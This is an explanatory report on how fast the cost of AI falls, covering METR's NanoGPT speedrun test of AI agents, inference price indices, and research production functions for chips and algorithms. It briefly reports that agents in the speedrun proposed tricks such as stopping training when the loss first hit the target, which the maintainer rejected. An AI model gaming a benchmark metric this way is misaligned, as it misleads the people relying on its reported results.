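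METR used the human cost to define an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The agent does better than the human below that budget and worse above it. METR gave each of six models up to $10,000 for computing and model use, and started them from the record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Their apparent gains came from random variation in training times and vanished when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The best two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, cut training time by about 1.5 percent and 1 percent, while $10,000 of human labour should cut it by about 4 percent. The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work.

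| Human cost of a 1 percent gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a more efficient setup would have achieved the same gains for less money. It doubts the final gains would have been much larger, because the agents' returns diminished quickly. Earlier agents had also contributed to the starting code, so it probably already included some of the improvements that agents find most easily.

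The contest's maintainer judged about 70 percent of the two best agents' ideas worth accepting, but these accounted for only 50 to 60 percent of the agents' speedup. The maintainer praised GPT-5.5's faster method of loading data and rejected tricks such as stopping training as soon as the loss first reached the target. Most of the accepted ideas were adjustments to settings, and would be of little use for other models. Prime Intellect, an AI company that ran its own agents on the speedrun, likewise found that they were good at tuning settings and combining known methods but depended on new human records for fresh ideas.

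Agents can look more inventive than they are when they recall existing methods. METR discarded runs that started from a 2024 record after one model recalled later winning methods by name. It found no sign that any model could recall the records set after the March 2026 starting point.

METR's test covers agents working alone, with models that are no longer the newest. By April 2026, the official history credited four records to AI agents working with people. One of these agents, Station, found that the software had been ignoring a setting for months, which no contestant had noticed. In June, Wang (2026) reported that an AI system from Recursive had cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. At METR's rate, that 3 percent improvement would have cost about $7,400 in human labour, but the record alone doesn't show whether the AI system cost less.

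## Market prices of AI services

Training efficiency affects the cost of building a model, but customers pay to use one. Developers usually sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send text to a model and receive a reply. They charge separately for the tokens a customer sends (input) and receives (output). Du notes that GPT-3 cost $60 per million input tokens in June 2020, while Google's much stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 in February 2025, 600 times less.

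The cost of a task depends on the number of tokens used as well as the price per token, and models use very different numbers of tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. To score about 27 percent, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used 5 million that December. The number of tokens fell by a factor of 8.6 but the total cost fell only about threefold, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much.

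### The cheapest route to a fixed score

One way to track prices is to pick a benchmark score and find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. An early Epoch AI analysis did this with token prices and found that they fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and score. It didn't count how many tokens each model used, so a reasoning model that wrote ten times as much per answer could look as cheap as one that answered immediately.

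Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest prices on offer, which they recovered from archived web pages for April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted

ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(s / (1 − s)) + β₂ × t

Here s is the score, t is time in years and β₂ is the yearly change in log cost at a fixed score. Cost therefore falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year. The main sample leaves out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one.

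For GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.4 to 11.5. For competition mathematics, it fell by a factor of 11.7 a year (5.3 to 25.9). For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, the estimate is a factor of 4.7 a year, but with only 13 data points the interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the cost may not have fallen. When the sample includes every model, the estimates are lower, at 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6 respectively.

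A price can fall because algorithms improve, because chips get cheaper or because sellers accept lower margins. Gundlach and colleagues removed the effect of margins by looking at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Any company with suitable chips can sell access to such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They divided the fall in open-model prices by 1.43, their figure for yearly hardware improvement, and attributed the rest to algorithms. The table multiplies these components together. Its third row is the ratio between the trend for all models and the trend for open models.

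| Component of the yearly fall in cost | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |
| Hardware | 1.43 times | 1.43 times |
| Competition and other differences from open models | 1.15 times | 2.5 times |
| Total | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |

The two tests give similar estimates of the algorithmic gain, but the interval for science questions is wide, at 1.5 to 6.8 times. The result also depends on the figure used for hardware improvement. The price-performance of AI chips sold nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, and dividing by 1.9 instead of 1.43 would lower the algorithmic gain to about 2.4 times. As in the estimates for training, "algorithms" here includes better data and distillation. In Du's own decomposition, a productivity residual accounts for slightly more than the whole price fall and hardware for almost none of it, but a residual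 calculated from prices can also include shrinking profit margins.

*The plunging price of thought*, an Epoch AI report by Roodman with Emberson (2026), covers five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. It finds that the cost of achieving a given score has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary by Roodman and Bye (2026), puts the annual drop at 7- to 10-fold for game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. In its most striking example, an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025 scored 75 percent on GPQA Diamond at $0.30 a question, and GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score within 18 months at $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop, or about 80-fold a year.

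The cost of a given level of AI performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches that level. Roodman and Bye report that it falls by a factor of 75 per year at first, but by a factor of only 4.7 per year two years later. They suggest that the first seller can briefly charge a premium, which competition then removes. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern on GPQA Diamond, where costs fell by a factor of 31 per year in the highest band of scores and 1.7 in the lowest. An average rate across performance levels therefore depends on how many of those levels were reached recently.

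Costs can also fall unevenly. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that, in Epoch AI's data, costs on FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. A customer who applied the average rate of decline to that benchmark in 2025 would have expected savings long before they came.

### Three ways to read the same price list

A fixed-score study tracks only the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while a price index covers the whole range of products on sale. In the invented example below, capability is a score on a common scale.

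| Model | Capability | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $5 | $5 |
| B | 2 | $10 | $10 |
| C | 3 | Not yet on sale | $8 |

A matched-model index shows no price decline because the prices of A and B have not changed. C affects the index only from year 3, when its price can first be compared with an earlier one.

A hedonic index can be estimated by regressing log price on capability and year. In this example, each point of capability adds 39 percent to the price. The average price (a geometric mean) is 4 percent higher in year 2, but average capability has risen by half a point, which should have added 18 percent. Dividing 1.04 by 1.18 gives about 0.88, so the quality-adjusted price fell by about 12 percent.

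The lowest price for a capability of at least 2 has fallen from $10 to $8, or 20 percent. The same five prices therefore give falls of zero, 11.5 and 20 percent, all correctly calculated. A is still on sale at $5, which limits the fall in the hedonic index but doesn't matter to someone looking for the cheapest model with a capability of at least 2.

### Price indices for real models

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) builds matched-model and hedonic indices from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Its capability scale combines 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks, using a method much like that of the Epoch Capabilities Index. From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model indices fell 7 percent a year (0.07 in logarithms). The main hedonic index fell about 40 percent a year (0.51 in logarithms), with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent. Official processor prices had shown a similar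 gap between the two kinds of index after Intel stopped cutting the prices of older chips.

New models account for the whole difference. The average posted price rose by 0.07 a year, while the rising capability of the models on sale was equivalent to a fall of 0.58. Half of the total decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026 the index rose by 0.05, with an interval of −0.19 to +0.28, so Zhu finds no clear fall in that period.

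These data do not establish that prices had stopped falling. A model can enter Zhu's data a month after its launch, so GPT-5.6 Luna may have narrowly missed the July cutoff. Zhu also collected prices for August 2026, and including them raises the rate from 0.51 to 0.73. But those prices came from a different source, and the 203 models priced in both months had a median price change of zero. Zhu therefore attributes the August drop to the change of source and excludes the August prices.

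### How contaminated tests affect the price

Benchmark questions and answers can leak into training data, a problem known as contamination. A cheap model that has seen the questions may score higher than its general ability justifies, so the price of reaching a fixed score can fall faster than the price of the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Distillation can have a similar effect, since Epoch AI notes that distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and to be more brittle elsewhere.

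Zhu tested the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on the capability scale. Of the nine that allowed a comparison between release years, six behaved differently for newer models than for older ones of similar overall capability. Contamination could cause this, but so could other changes in how developers train their models.

Removing the six suspect benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new orders. But with the capability estimates taken at face value, it lowered the annual decline in the price index from 0.89 to 0.38, mainly because the price premium for capability halved. A hedonic index depends on the distances between models as well as their order. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 give the same ranking as scores of 1, 2 and 10, but the last step is eight times as large in the second set.

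The capability estimates also contain random error, and Zhu tried three ways of allowing for it. Combining these with the choice of benchmarks gives six estimates of the annual price decline, ranging from 0.34 to 0.89 in logs, or 29 to 59 percent. All six central estimates are several times the matched-model figure, although two of the intervals include zero. The evidence that older indices miss much of the decline is stronger than the evidence for any particular rate.

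### From 13 times a year to 40 percent

A 13-fold yearly fall is a decline of 2.56 in natural logarithms, five times Zhu's 0.51. The table gives the main estimates on the same scale. The OECD figure comes from Zhu's comparison with earlier work and covers images and other media as well as text.

| Measure | Period | Log decline per year | Times cheaper per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | January 2025 to July 2026 | 0.07 | 1.07 |
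| Zhu, hedonic index | January 2025 to July 2026 | 0.51 | 1.7 |
| Zhu, cheapest token from a highly capable model | January 2025 to July 2026 | 0.84 | 2.3 |
| OECD, quality-adjusted index | March 2023 to January 2025 | 0.88 | 2.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, science questions | April 2024 to November 2025 | 1.67 | 5.3 |
| Zhu, hedonic index of 56 widely used models | 2025 | 1.94 | 7 |
| Roodman, fixed scores on five benchmarks | Since 2023 | 2.56 | 13 |

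Using the price of the cheapest model instead of the average closes only part of the gap. In Zhu's data, the lowest token price among models above the 75th percentile of capability (as of January 2025) fell by 0.84 a year. Even this may overstate the effect of better technology, because the number of models above that threshold grew from 7 to 258, and the lowest of 258 prices tends to be lower than the lowest of 7.

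Another part of the gap comes from how the studies treat the number of tokens used. Zhu's main index tracks the price per token, while the fixed-score studies track the cost of running the whole test. If a new model has the same capability scores and price per token as an older one but answers with a fifth of the tokens, the fixed-score cost falls fivefold and the per-token index does not change. The studies also cover different periods, since Roodman's data include 2023 and 2024, before Zhu's window begins.

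The choice of models seems to affect the estimated price decline most. For 56 models with usage records on OpenRouter, a marketplace that directs requests to many providers, Zhu's hedonic index fell by a factor of 7 in 2025. When the models were weighted by tokens used, it fell by a factor of 21, with an interval of 5 to 58. Zhu's main index gives equal weight to models that hardly anyone uses, so it may understate how fast prices fell for typical customers. But 56 models on one marketplace are too few to establish the rate for the whole market.

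The figures suit different purposes. A company that needs a fixed level of ability and can switch models freely should expect savings closer to the fixed-score rates. The matched-model figure applies to a customer who never switches. A statistical agency that wants to convert AI revenue into quantities needs something like the hedonic index, because its measure has to cover the whole market.

### The cost of a completed task

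Customers care about the cost of finished work, which is much harder to track than the cost of a token or a test question. Zhu multiplied each model's price by the number of tokens it used on a fixed set of tasks and built three hedonic indices from the results. One rose by 0.31 a year, another by 0.79, and the third fell by 0.48, but all three uncertainty intervals include zero. The token counts all date from July or August 2026, and Zhu also applied them to earlier months, so the indices do not capture changes over time in how many tokens a model uses.

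These results don't contradict Roodman's 13-fold rate. Zhu's task data include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Roodman's study. The CatalystNeuro company blog post *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* uses task costs from Artificial Analysis, the testing firm Zhu also uses, and finds that a given level of capability costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier. Like Roodman's study, it follows a fixed level of capability, while Zhu covers models at all levels.

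Even a good task index would leave out some of the cost of using AI. A reader named Mira, commenting on the summary by Roodman and Bye, pointed out that open-ended work also involves retries, software to check the results and a person to approve them. If the model costs $1 per task and the checking costs $5, a 13-fold fall in the model's price would lower the total from $6 to $5.08, about 15 percent.

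### Discounts and losses

All these studies use list prices. Large customers may negotiate discounts, and many sellers charge less for repeated text or for work that can wait. The prices customers actually pay have fallen faster than the indices show if discounts have grown, and more slowly if they have shrunk. Zhu could not tell which had happened because enterprise contracts are mostly private.

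Investor subsidies may also explain some of the fall in prices. Nils Lehr, another commenter on the Epoch AI summary, argued that AI companies make large losses and that prices are low partly because the companies subsidize users. The blog post *The Drugs Are Taking Hold* (2025) compares the industry to a drug dealer who gives away the first dose, and argues that prices are already rising now that customers depend on the product.

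A subsidy changes the price trend only if it grows. Suppose that two years ago sellers charged exactly what their service cost to provide, and that they now charge half of what it costs. A 13-fold yearly fall in price is a 169-fold fall over two years, and the subsidy would explain a factor of 2. The remaining 84-fold fall is still about 9-fold a year. Zhu's index fell only 2.1-fold over its 18 months, so a subsidy that grew this much in that time could explain nearly all of the fall. Subsidies are therefore a weak objection to the fixed-score results but a potentially serious one to the hedonic index as a measure of technology.

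A developer can charge more than each reply costs to run and still lose money because it is training its next model, so company losses don't reveal the size of any subsidy. Open-model prices offer a rough check, since the companies that host these models have no training costs to recover if someone else paid for the training. Those prices fell by a factor of 4 to 5 a year on both tests with enough data. Hosts might also sell at a loss to win customers, but the fall is unlikely to depend on any single company doing so.

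### Rising costs at the frontier

While old capabilities get cheaper, the newest ones cost more. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best available model on their three benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. In their example of how both trends can hold at once, the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, so the cost of the best result rises tenfold. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

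Higher spending explains some of the progress in test scores. Among the best-value models on GPQA Diamond, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 1.30 a year, but only by 0.68 when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the test fixed. About half the improvement was therefore associated with more expensive inference. Holding cost fixed made much less difference on the mathematics and software tests.

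Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, argues that this could limit further progress. As Epoch AI's response describes his argument, reinforcement learning improves models largely by teaching them to use longer outputs well, so customers have to pay for many more tokens to get the benefit. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but each user pays for inference on every task.

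Second, Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gives poor returns on compute. In OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning model, o1, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20 to 80 percent. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. Matching the gain from inference would therefore take roughly two increases of 100 times each, or 10,000 times the training compute.

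Epoch AI argues that a new capability can be expensive at first but does not stay expensive. It estimates that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, as smaller models learn from larger ones, reasoning becomes more concise and chips improve. If the cost fell tenfold each year, a job that an AI could first do for $50,000 would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

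It also considers the estimate for reinforcement learning too uncertain to rely on. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its charts, and the slopes are based on only a few points. In a separate study at much smaller scale, one training method had more than twice the slope of another. If a better method doubled the slope in OpenAI's chart, the same gain would require about 100 times the compute instead of 10,000 times.

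The reply is more convincing about old capabilities than about new ones. Ord is concerned with the cost of reaching new capabilities, and each may initially cost more than the last, even if it soon becomes cheap. Gundlach and colleagues add that developers bear this cost too, because reinforcement learning requires a model to attempt many tasks. Longer attempts make each round of training and testing more expensive.

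How long a new capability stays expensive depends on which price trend applies to it. The price of the $50,000 job would fall to $500 in two years if prices fell tenfold a year, in almost three years if they fell fivefold, and in nine years at Zhu's rate of 40 percent a year. The faster rates come from short test questions, and Epoch AI warns that very small models may never manage long, varied work. No one has yet established a rate for such work, so it is unclear whether the burden Ord describes would last two years or nine.

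### How demand responds to price and quality

Whether cheaper AI leads to higher or lower spending depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. A 13-fold price fall raises total spending by about two thirds if the elasticity is 1.2, but cuts it by 40 percent if the elasticity is 0.8. CatalystNeuro expects spending to rise, an outcome often called the Jevons paradox, in which people find so many new uses for a cheaper resource that they spend more on it. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, presents cheaper tokens as a threat to the industry, which would make sense if demand responded weakly to price.

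*Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026) reports a 25-fold increase in tokens, but inferring a price elasticity from that figure is risky. If the increase took one year and falling prices caused all of it, dividing the growth in log volume, 3.2, by the matched-model price decline of 0.07 gives an elasticity of 46. The hedonic decline gives about 6, and the 13-fold rate gives about 1.3. But many of the extra tokens probably came from new users, from reasoning models that write more per answer, and from tasks that earlier models could not do at any price.

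The ideal evidence would be a price change on an unchanged model, but this is rare. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data of a seller changing a proprietary model's token price. Prices usually change when a new model is released, so price and quality change together, which is also a problem for learning curves.

Changes in market share offer some evidence that buyers respond to price. In May 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek began selling its V2 model at $0.14 per million input tokens, when OpenAI's GPT-4o cost $5. Du identifies that month as a turning point after which competition drove prices down faster, and reports that DeepSeek's market share rose from zero to 13 percent within 18 months. OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 percent over three years. DeepSeek's models also improved during this period, so low prices may not be the only reason its share grew.

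Buyers consider more than price. Martindale reports that mid-tier models deliver 90 percent of the top models' capability at a sixth of the cost, yet customers still buy the top models. The last 10 percent of capability may determine whether a model can do a difficult job at all. In Du's comparison of benchmark quality per dollar, Anthropic scores 0.04, OpenAI 0.12, and Meta's open models 0.26. Some customers may also value reliability or speed, which a general capability score doesn't measure.

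Zhu estimates how much more sellers across the market charge for more capable models. Whether this premium has risen or fallen depends on which benchmarks are used to measure capability. With all the benchmarks included and the capability estimates taken at face value, a model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 3.5 times as much in the earliest 13-month period and 1.9 times as much in the latest. Without the six suspect benchmarks, the ratio rose from 1.3 to 1.6.

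## Research effort and diminishing returns

Economists use research production functions to study how much research each drop in the cost of AI took, since prices show only how fast the cost fell. They first used these functions to explain the growth of whole economies and later applied them to single technologies, including computer chips and software.

### From Romer to Jones

In Paul Romer's 1990 model of economic growth, technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. If 1,000 researchers improve a technology by 2 percent a year, they can keep doing so forever, and permanently doubling their number would permanently raise the rate to 4 percent a year.

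Charles Jones objected in 1995 that history looks different. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculate that research effort in the United States rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. Romer's model predicts that productivity should have grown 23 times as fast by the end, but it grew somewhat more slowly than at the start. Jones's own model has two extra parameters, λ and β:

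dA/dt = θ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort and θ is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

g_A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A value of λ below 1 means that researchers partly duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles the immediate rate of progress. A value of β above 0 means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If β is 1 and effort stays constant, the growth rate halves each time the technology doubles. Romer's model is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0.

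For technology to grow at a steady rate, R^λ must grow exactly as fast as A^β, so that the two cancel out. This means that λ × g_R = β × g_A, where g_R is the growth rate of research effort. Rearranging gives the return to research:

r = λ / β = g_A / g_R

Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 1, so r is 0.5. If effort grows by 20 percent a year, technology grows by 10 percent a year. If effort then stops growing, technology takes ten years to double, by which time its growth rate has fallen to 5 percent. The next doubling takes twenty years. Permanently doubling effort would speed up progress for a while, but in the long run would only make the technology 2^r, or 1.41, times as good as it would otherwise be.

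To keep the technology improving at the same pace, research effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) with each doubling. That factor is 4 if r is 0.5, 2 if r is 1, and 1.41 if r is 2.

Dividing one growth rate by the other gives the right value of r only when growth is steady. In the example, technology doubles in the ten years after effort stops growing, so dividing the growth rates for that decade means dividing by zero. This makes r appear infinite when it is really 0.5.

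However, steady growth makes it possible to estimate r but not λ or β separately. In the US data, the logarithms of research effort and productivity are almost perfectly correlated, at 0.974. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, calculate that 67 years of such data provide about as much information about the separate parameters as 3 years of uncorrelated data would.

### Moore's law and the number of researchers

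National totals can mislead if researchers spread out over more products, because the number working on each product may not have changed. Bloom and colleagues therefore studied individual technologies, including crops, medical treatments and computer chips. Their best-known case is Moore's law in its original sense, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. This is growth of about 35 percent a year (compounded continuously), which they treat as constant from 1971 to 2014.

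The measure of research effort is the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, divided by the average income of college-educated men. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, although some of it paid for equipment. The measure also gives less weight to less talented researchers, provided that firms pay them less.

Research effort rose 18-fold over the period while the pace of progress stayed the same, so each doubling took 18 times as many researchers by the end. The 2020 version in the *American Economic Review* repeats this finding. Effort grew by 6.8 percent a year, so r is 35 / 6.8, or about 5.1.

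The result depends on which research is included. Firms such as IBM and Samsung make many products besides processors, so Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate how much of each firm's research concerned semiconductors. The last two columns of the table follow from their growth rates.

| Measure of effort | Increase, 1971 to 2014 | Growth per year | r | Extra effort for each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
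| Narrow, weighted by semiconductor patents | 8 times | 4.8% | 7.3 | 10% |
| Baseline | 18 times | 6.8% | 5.1 | 14% |
| Broad, with less weight on conglomerates | 26 times | 7.6% | 4.6 | 16% |
| Intel only | 347 times | 13.6% | 2.6 | 31% |

Intel's figure is so high because the company was tiny in 1971, with 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending. Counting Intel alone leaves out most of the industry's early research, which makes effort appear to grow faster than it did. Bloom and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by including firms that have since faded, such as Fairchild. They are less worried about help from other fields, such as materials science, because it would make chip research look more productive, and they found that its productivity had fallen.

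Some critics question whether every doubling is the same amount of progress. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* argues that recent doublings added millions of times as many transistors as the first one did, so it isn't surprising that they took more researchers. On the figures of Bloom and colleagues, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three million-fold while effort grew 18-fold, so the number of transistors added per researcher rose more than 100,000-fold. Bloom and colleagues accept that their title depends on a definition, and that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be more accurate. Percentages are the natural unit for economic growth because incomes also grow by percentages.

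The objection that effort may not have driven progress is harder to answer. Bloom and colleagues assume that transistor counts grew at a constant rate, so their calculation would give the same r if chips had improved by 35 percent a year regardless of what firms spent. Erdil and colleagues tested this possibility on US productivity data, which do vary from year to year, and could not rule out that measured effort had no effect (p = 0.13). They think this strengthens an earlier argument by Alexey Guzey and others that Bloom and colleagues' findings, especially on Moore's law, change under other reasonable measures of effort.

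Few people doubt that chips improve because engineers work on them, but the statistical result means that these data can't show how much the work matters. The estimate of r therefore holds only if the Jones model and the measure of effort are both right. The conclusion that progress takes more and more effort is more robust, since all the measures of chip research rose at least 8-fold. A later study by Boeing and Hünermund, cited on the blog Nintil, found the same pattern outside the United States.

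### Chess engines and other software

Software offers a closer comparison with AI algorithms. Erdil and colleagues had the best data for Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved since 2013. They measured its efficiency by counting a gain of 99 rating points as halving the computing needed for the same playing strength. They measured research effort by the number of tests that volunteers' computers ran each day to check proposed changes.

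Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent, a ratio of 2.4. But progress wasn't steady, partly because a switch to neural networks in 2020 caused a jump. Erdil and colleagues therefore fitted a version of the Jones model that allows for random variation and jumps. It gives a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If this estimate is right, each doubling of efficiency takes about 2.3 times as many tests as the one before. With tests still growing by 23 percent a year, progress would eventually slow from 55 to about 19 percent a year.

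In this case the data suggest that effort matters (p = 0.004), though volunteers may also run more tests when progress looks promising, a problem like the one Nordhaus found in learning curves. The jump in 2020 also shows that outside ideas can matter, since it drew on years of neural network research elsewhere that the count of chess tests doesn't include.

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one estimate each of how fast efficiency had grown. They measured effort by the number of people who published papers on the subject. They started from a wide range of possible values for r, from 0.03 to 37, and narrowed it with the data. The fields include SAT solvers, which are programs that look for a way to satisfy a list of logical conditions; linear programming, which finds the best plan under constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule; and reinforcement learning, where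 efficiency means learning a task from fewer attempts.

| Field | Efficiency doubled every | r | 90 percent interval | Extra effort for each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers, 1997 to 2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | 22% |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015 to 2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 | 55% |
| Computer vision, 2012 to 2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 62% |
| Linear programming, 1998 to 2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 | 90% |

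Fast progress doesn't imply a high return to research. Computer vision improved much faster than SAT solvers, but its r is lower because the number of researchers also grew much faster. The estimate of that growth depends on how broadly one defines the field. Erdil and colleagues counted only authors who worked on both vision and deep learning, a group that was very small in 2012. A broader definition would start from a larger base, show slower growth in effort and give a higher r.

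The intervals also leave out some of the uncertainty, because they assume that the model and the data are right. For SAT solvers, Erdil and colleagues derived the doubling time from a two-year doubling time for hardware and a paper's remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

Each 1 percent gain in the NanoGPT speedrun has cost roughly the same, which looks more like Romer's model, but the data cover only one halving of the training time.

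### A rough value for AI

Cunningham and colleagues use the ratio of growth rates to estimate r for leading AI companies. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so r is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. On this estimate, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much effort as the last.

They count three kinds of effort: staff, experimental compute (used for research runs that don't produce a released model) and the compute used to run AI systems that help with research. To combine them, they weight the growth of each by its share of research spending. In an invented example, a company spends 40 percent of its research budget on staff and 60 percent on experimental compute. If staff doubles in a year and experimental compute quadruples, total effort grows by a factor of 2^0.4 × 4^0.6, or about 3. If efficiency also triples, r is about 1. Counting only staff would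 give an r of 1.6, and counting only experimental compute would give 0.8.

Some higher estimates for AI count researchers but not compute. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill also use estimates of inputs at AI companies. Measured in natural logarithms, compute grows by 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85 and efficiency by 1.1. If staff is the only input, r is 1.1 / 0.85, or about 1.3. If compute is included with a weight of two thirds, total effort grows by 1.15 a year and r falls to just under 1.

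The weight on compute matters even more for a company that hires researchers without buying more chips. With a weight of one third on staff, 1 percent more researchers means only a third of a percent more effort, so the long-run gain in efficiency is about 0.3 percent. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) gives compute a weight of only 0.2, because pay accounts for about 80 percent of the value added by American research organisations. That weight would raise r only to about 1.2 but would triple the gain from extra researchers alone, to about 0.9 percent.

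AI companies probably spend a much larger share of their budgets on compute than research organisations in general. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of developing leading models, which supports giving compute the higher weight. However, spending shares reflect each input's importance only if companies divide their budgets well. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams to measure compute's effect directly.

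### Errors in measuring effort and progress

Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of r for AI is only as accurate as the growth rates it uses for research effort and algorithmic efficiency. With effort tripling each year, r would be about 0.8 if efficiency improved by a factor of 2.5 a year, and 2.1 if it improved by a factor of 10. Some of the measured gain may also come from larger training runs, since some algorithms save more compute at larger scales. In that case, the calculation attributes to research effort some progress that would have stopped if training compute had stopped growing.

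Data on effort are worse. Staff figures usually cover all of a company's employees, including those in sales and support. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much companies spend on running AI systems for research, and this spending seems to be rising quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this spending out of their calculation because it was probably small when the efficiency data were collected. An estimate for 2026 would have to include it and would probably show effort growing much faster.

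Total spending is another possible measure, but it needs a suitable price index. Dividing by wages, as Bloom and colleagues did, would understate the growth of effort in AI, because compute, unlike labor, gets cheaper. If a company doubles its compute budget while price-performance improves by 49 percent, it can run about three times as many experiments. Dividing by wages would show effort only doubling, or growing even less if wages rose, so r would be too high.

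Older data on AI research have a similar problem. Douglas and Verstyuk assume that AI used a constant share of all computing, but they note that this share must have grown, so compute for AI research grew faster than their series shows. The revenue of Nvidia, whose chips many AI researchers use, rose from 3 percent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022.

Algorithmic efficiency also excludes progress in inference, although many researchers work on making finished models cheaper to run. If their share of the staff stays constant, total effort grows at the same rate as effort on training, so including them doesn't distort the estimate of r. But suppose a company shifts people towards inference, so that total effort triples while effort on training only doubles. If training efficiency triples, the true r for training is about 1.6, but a calculation based on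 total effort gives 1.

Leaving out inference also understates the gains from research, which include Chinchilla's lower running costs. If A included savings in both training and inference, r would probably be higher, but no one has established by how much.

### What a doubling costs in hardware and software

Taken at face value, the estimates suggest that diminishing returns are much weaker for chips than for AI algorithms. Research effort had to grow by about 14 percent for each doubling of transistor counts, but by about 100 percent for each doubling of algorithmic efficiency. If effort stopped growing and λ were 1 in both cases, then after five more doublings the rate of improvement would fall to about half its starting value for chips and about a thirty-second for algorithms.

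The gap may be smaller than it looks. The chip estimate covers four decades of an established industry, while the AI estimate covers a few years in which companies grew from very small beginnings. Counting only Intel's research halves the r for chips, which shows how much a small starting point can matter. SAT solvers have an r of 3.5, so software doesn't always have strongly diminishing returns. The measures of output also differ, because a chip with twice as many transistors isn't necessarily twice as fast or half as expensive.

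The parameter r measures how the cost changes from one doubling to the next, so a low r doesn't mean that a doubling is expensive today. Halving the training time in the NanoGPT speedrun cost roughly $170,000 in labour. Sustaining Moore's law took the research budgets of dozens of companies, and each new chip design also needs factories that can make it.

Software gains also spread faster than hardware gains. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation of AI's effects on the economy, uses the Jones equation for both, but a better algorithm improves the performance of every existing chip, while a better chip design improves only new ones. This difference is small for now because chip sales have grown so fast that more than 90 percent of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025 was less than two years old. It would matter more if sales levelled off.

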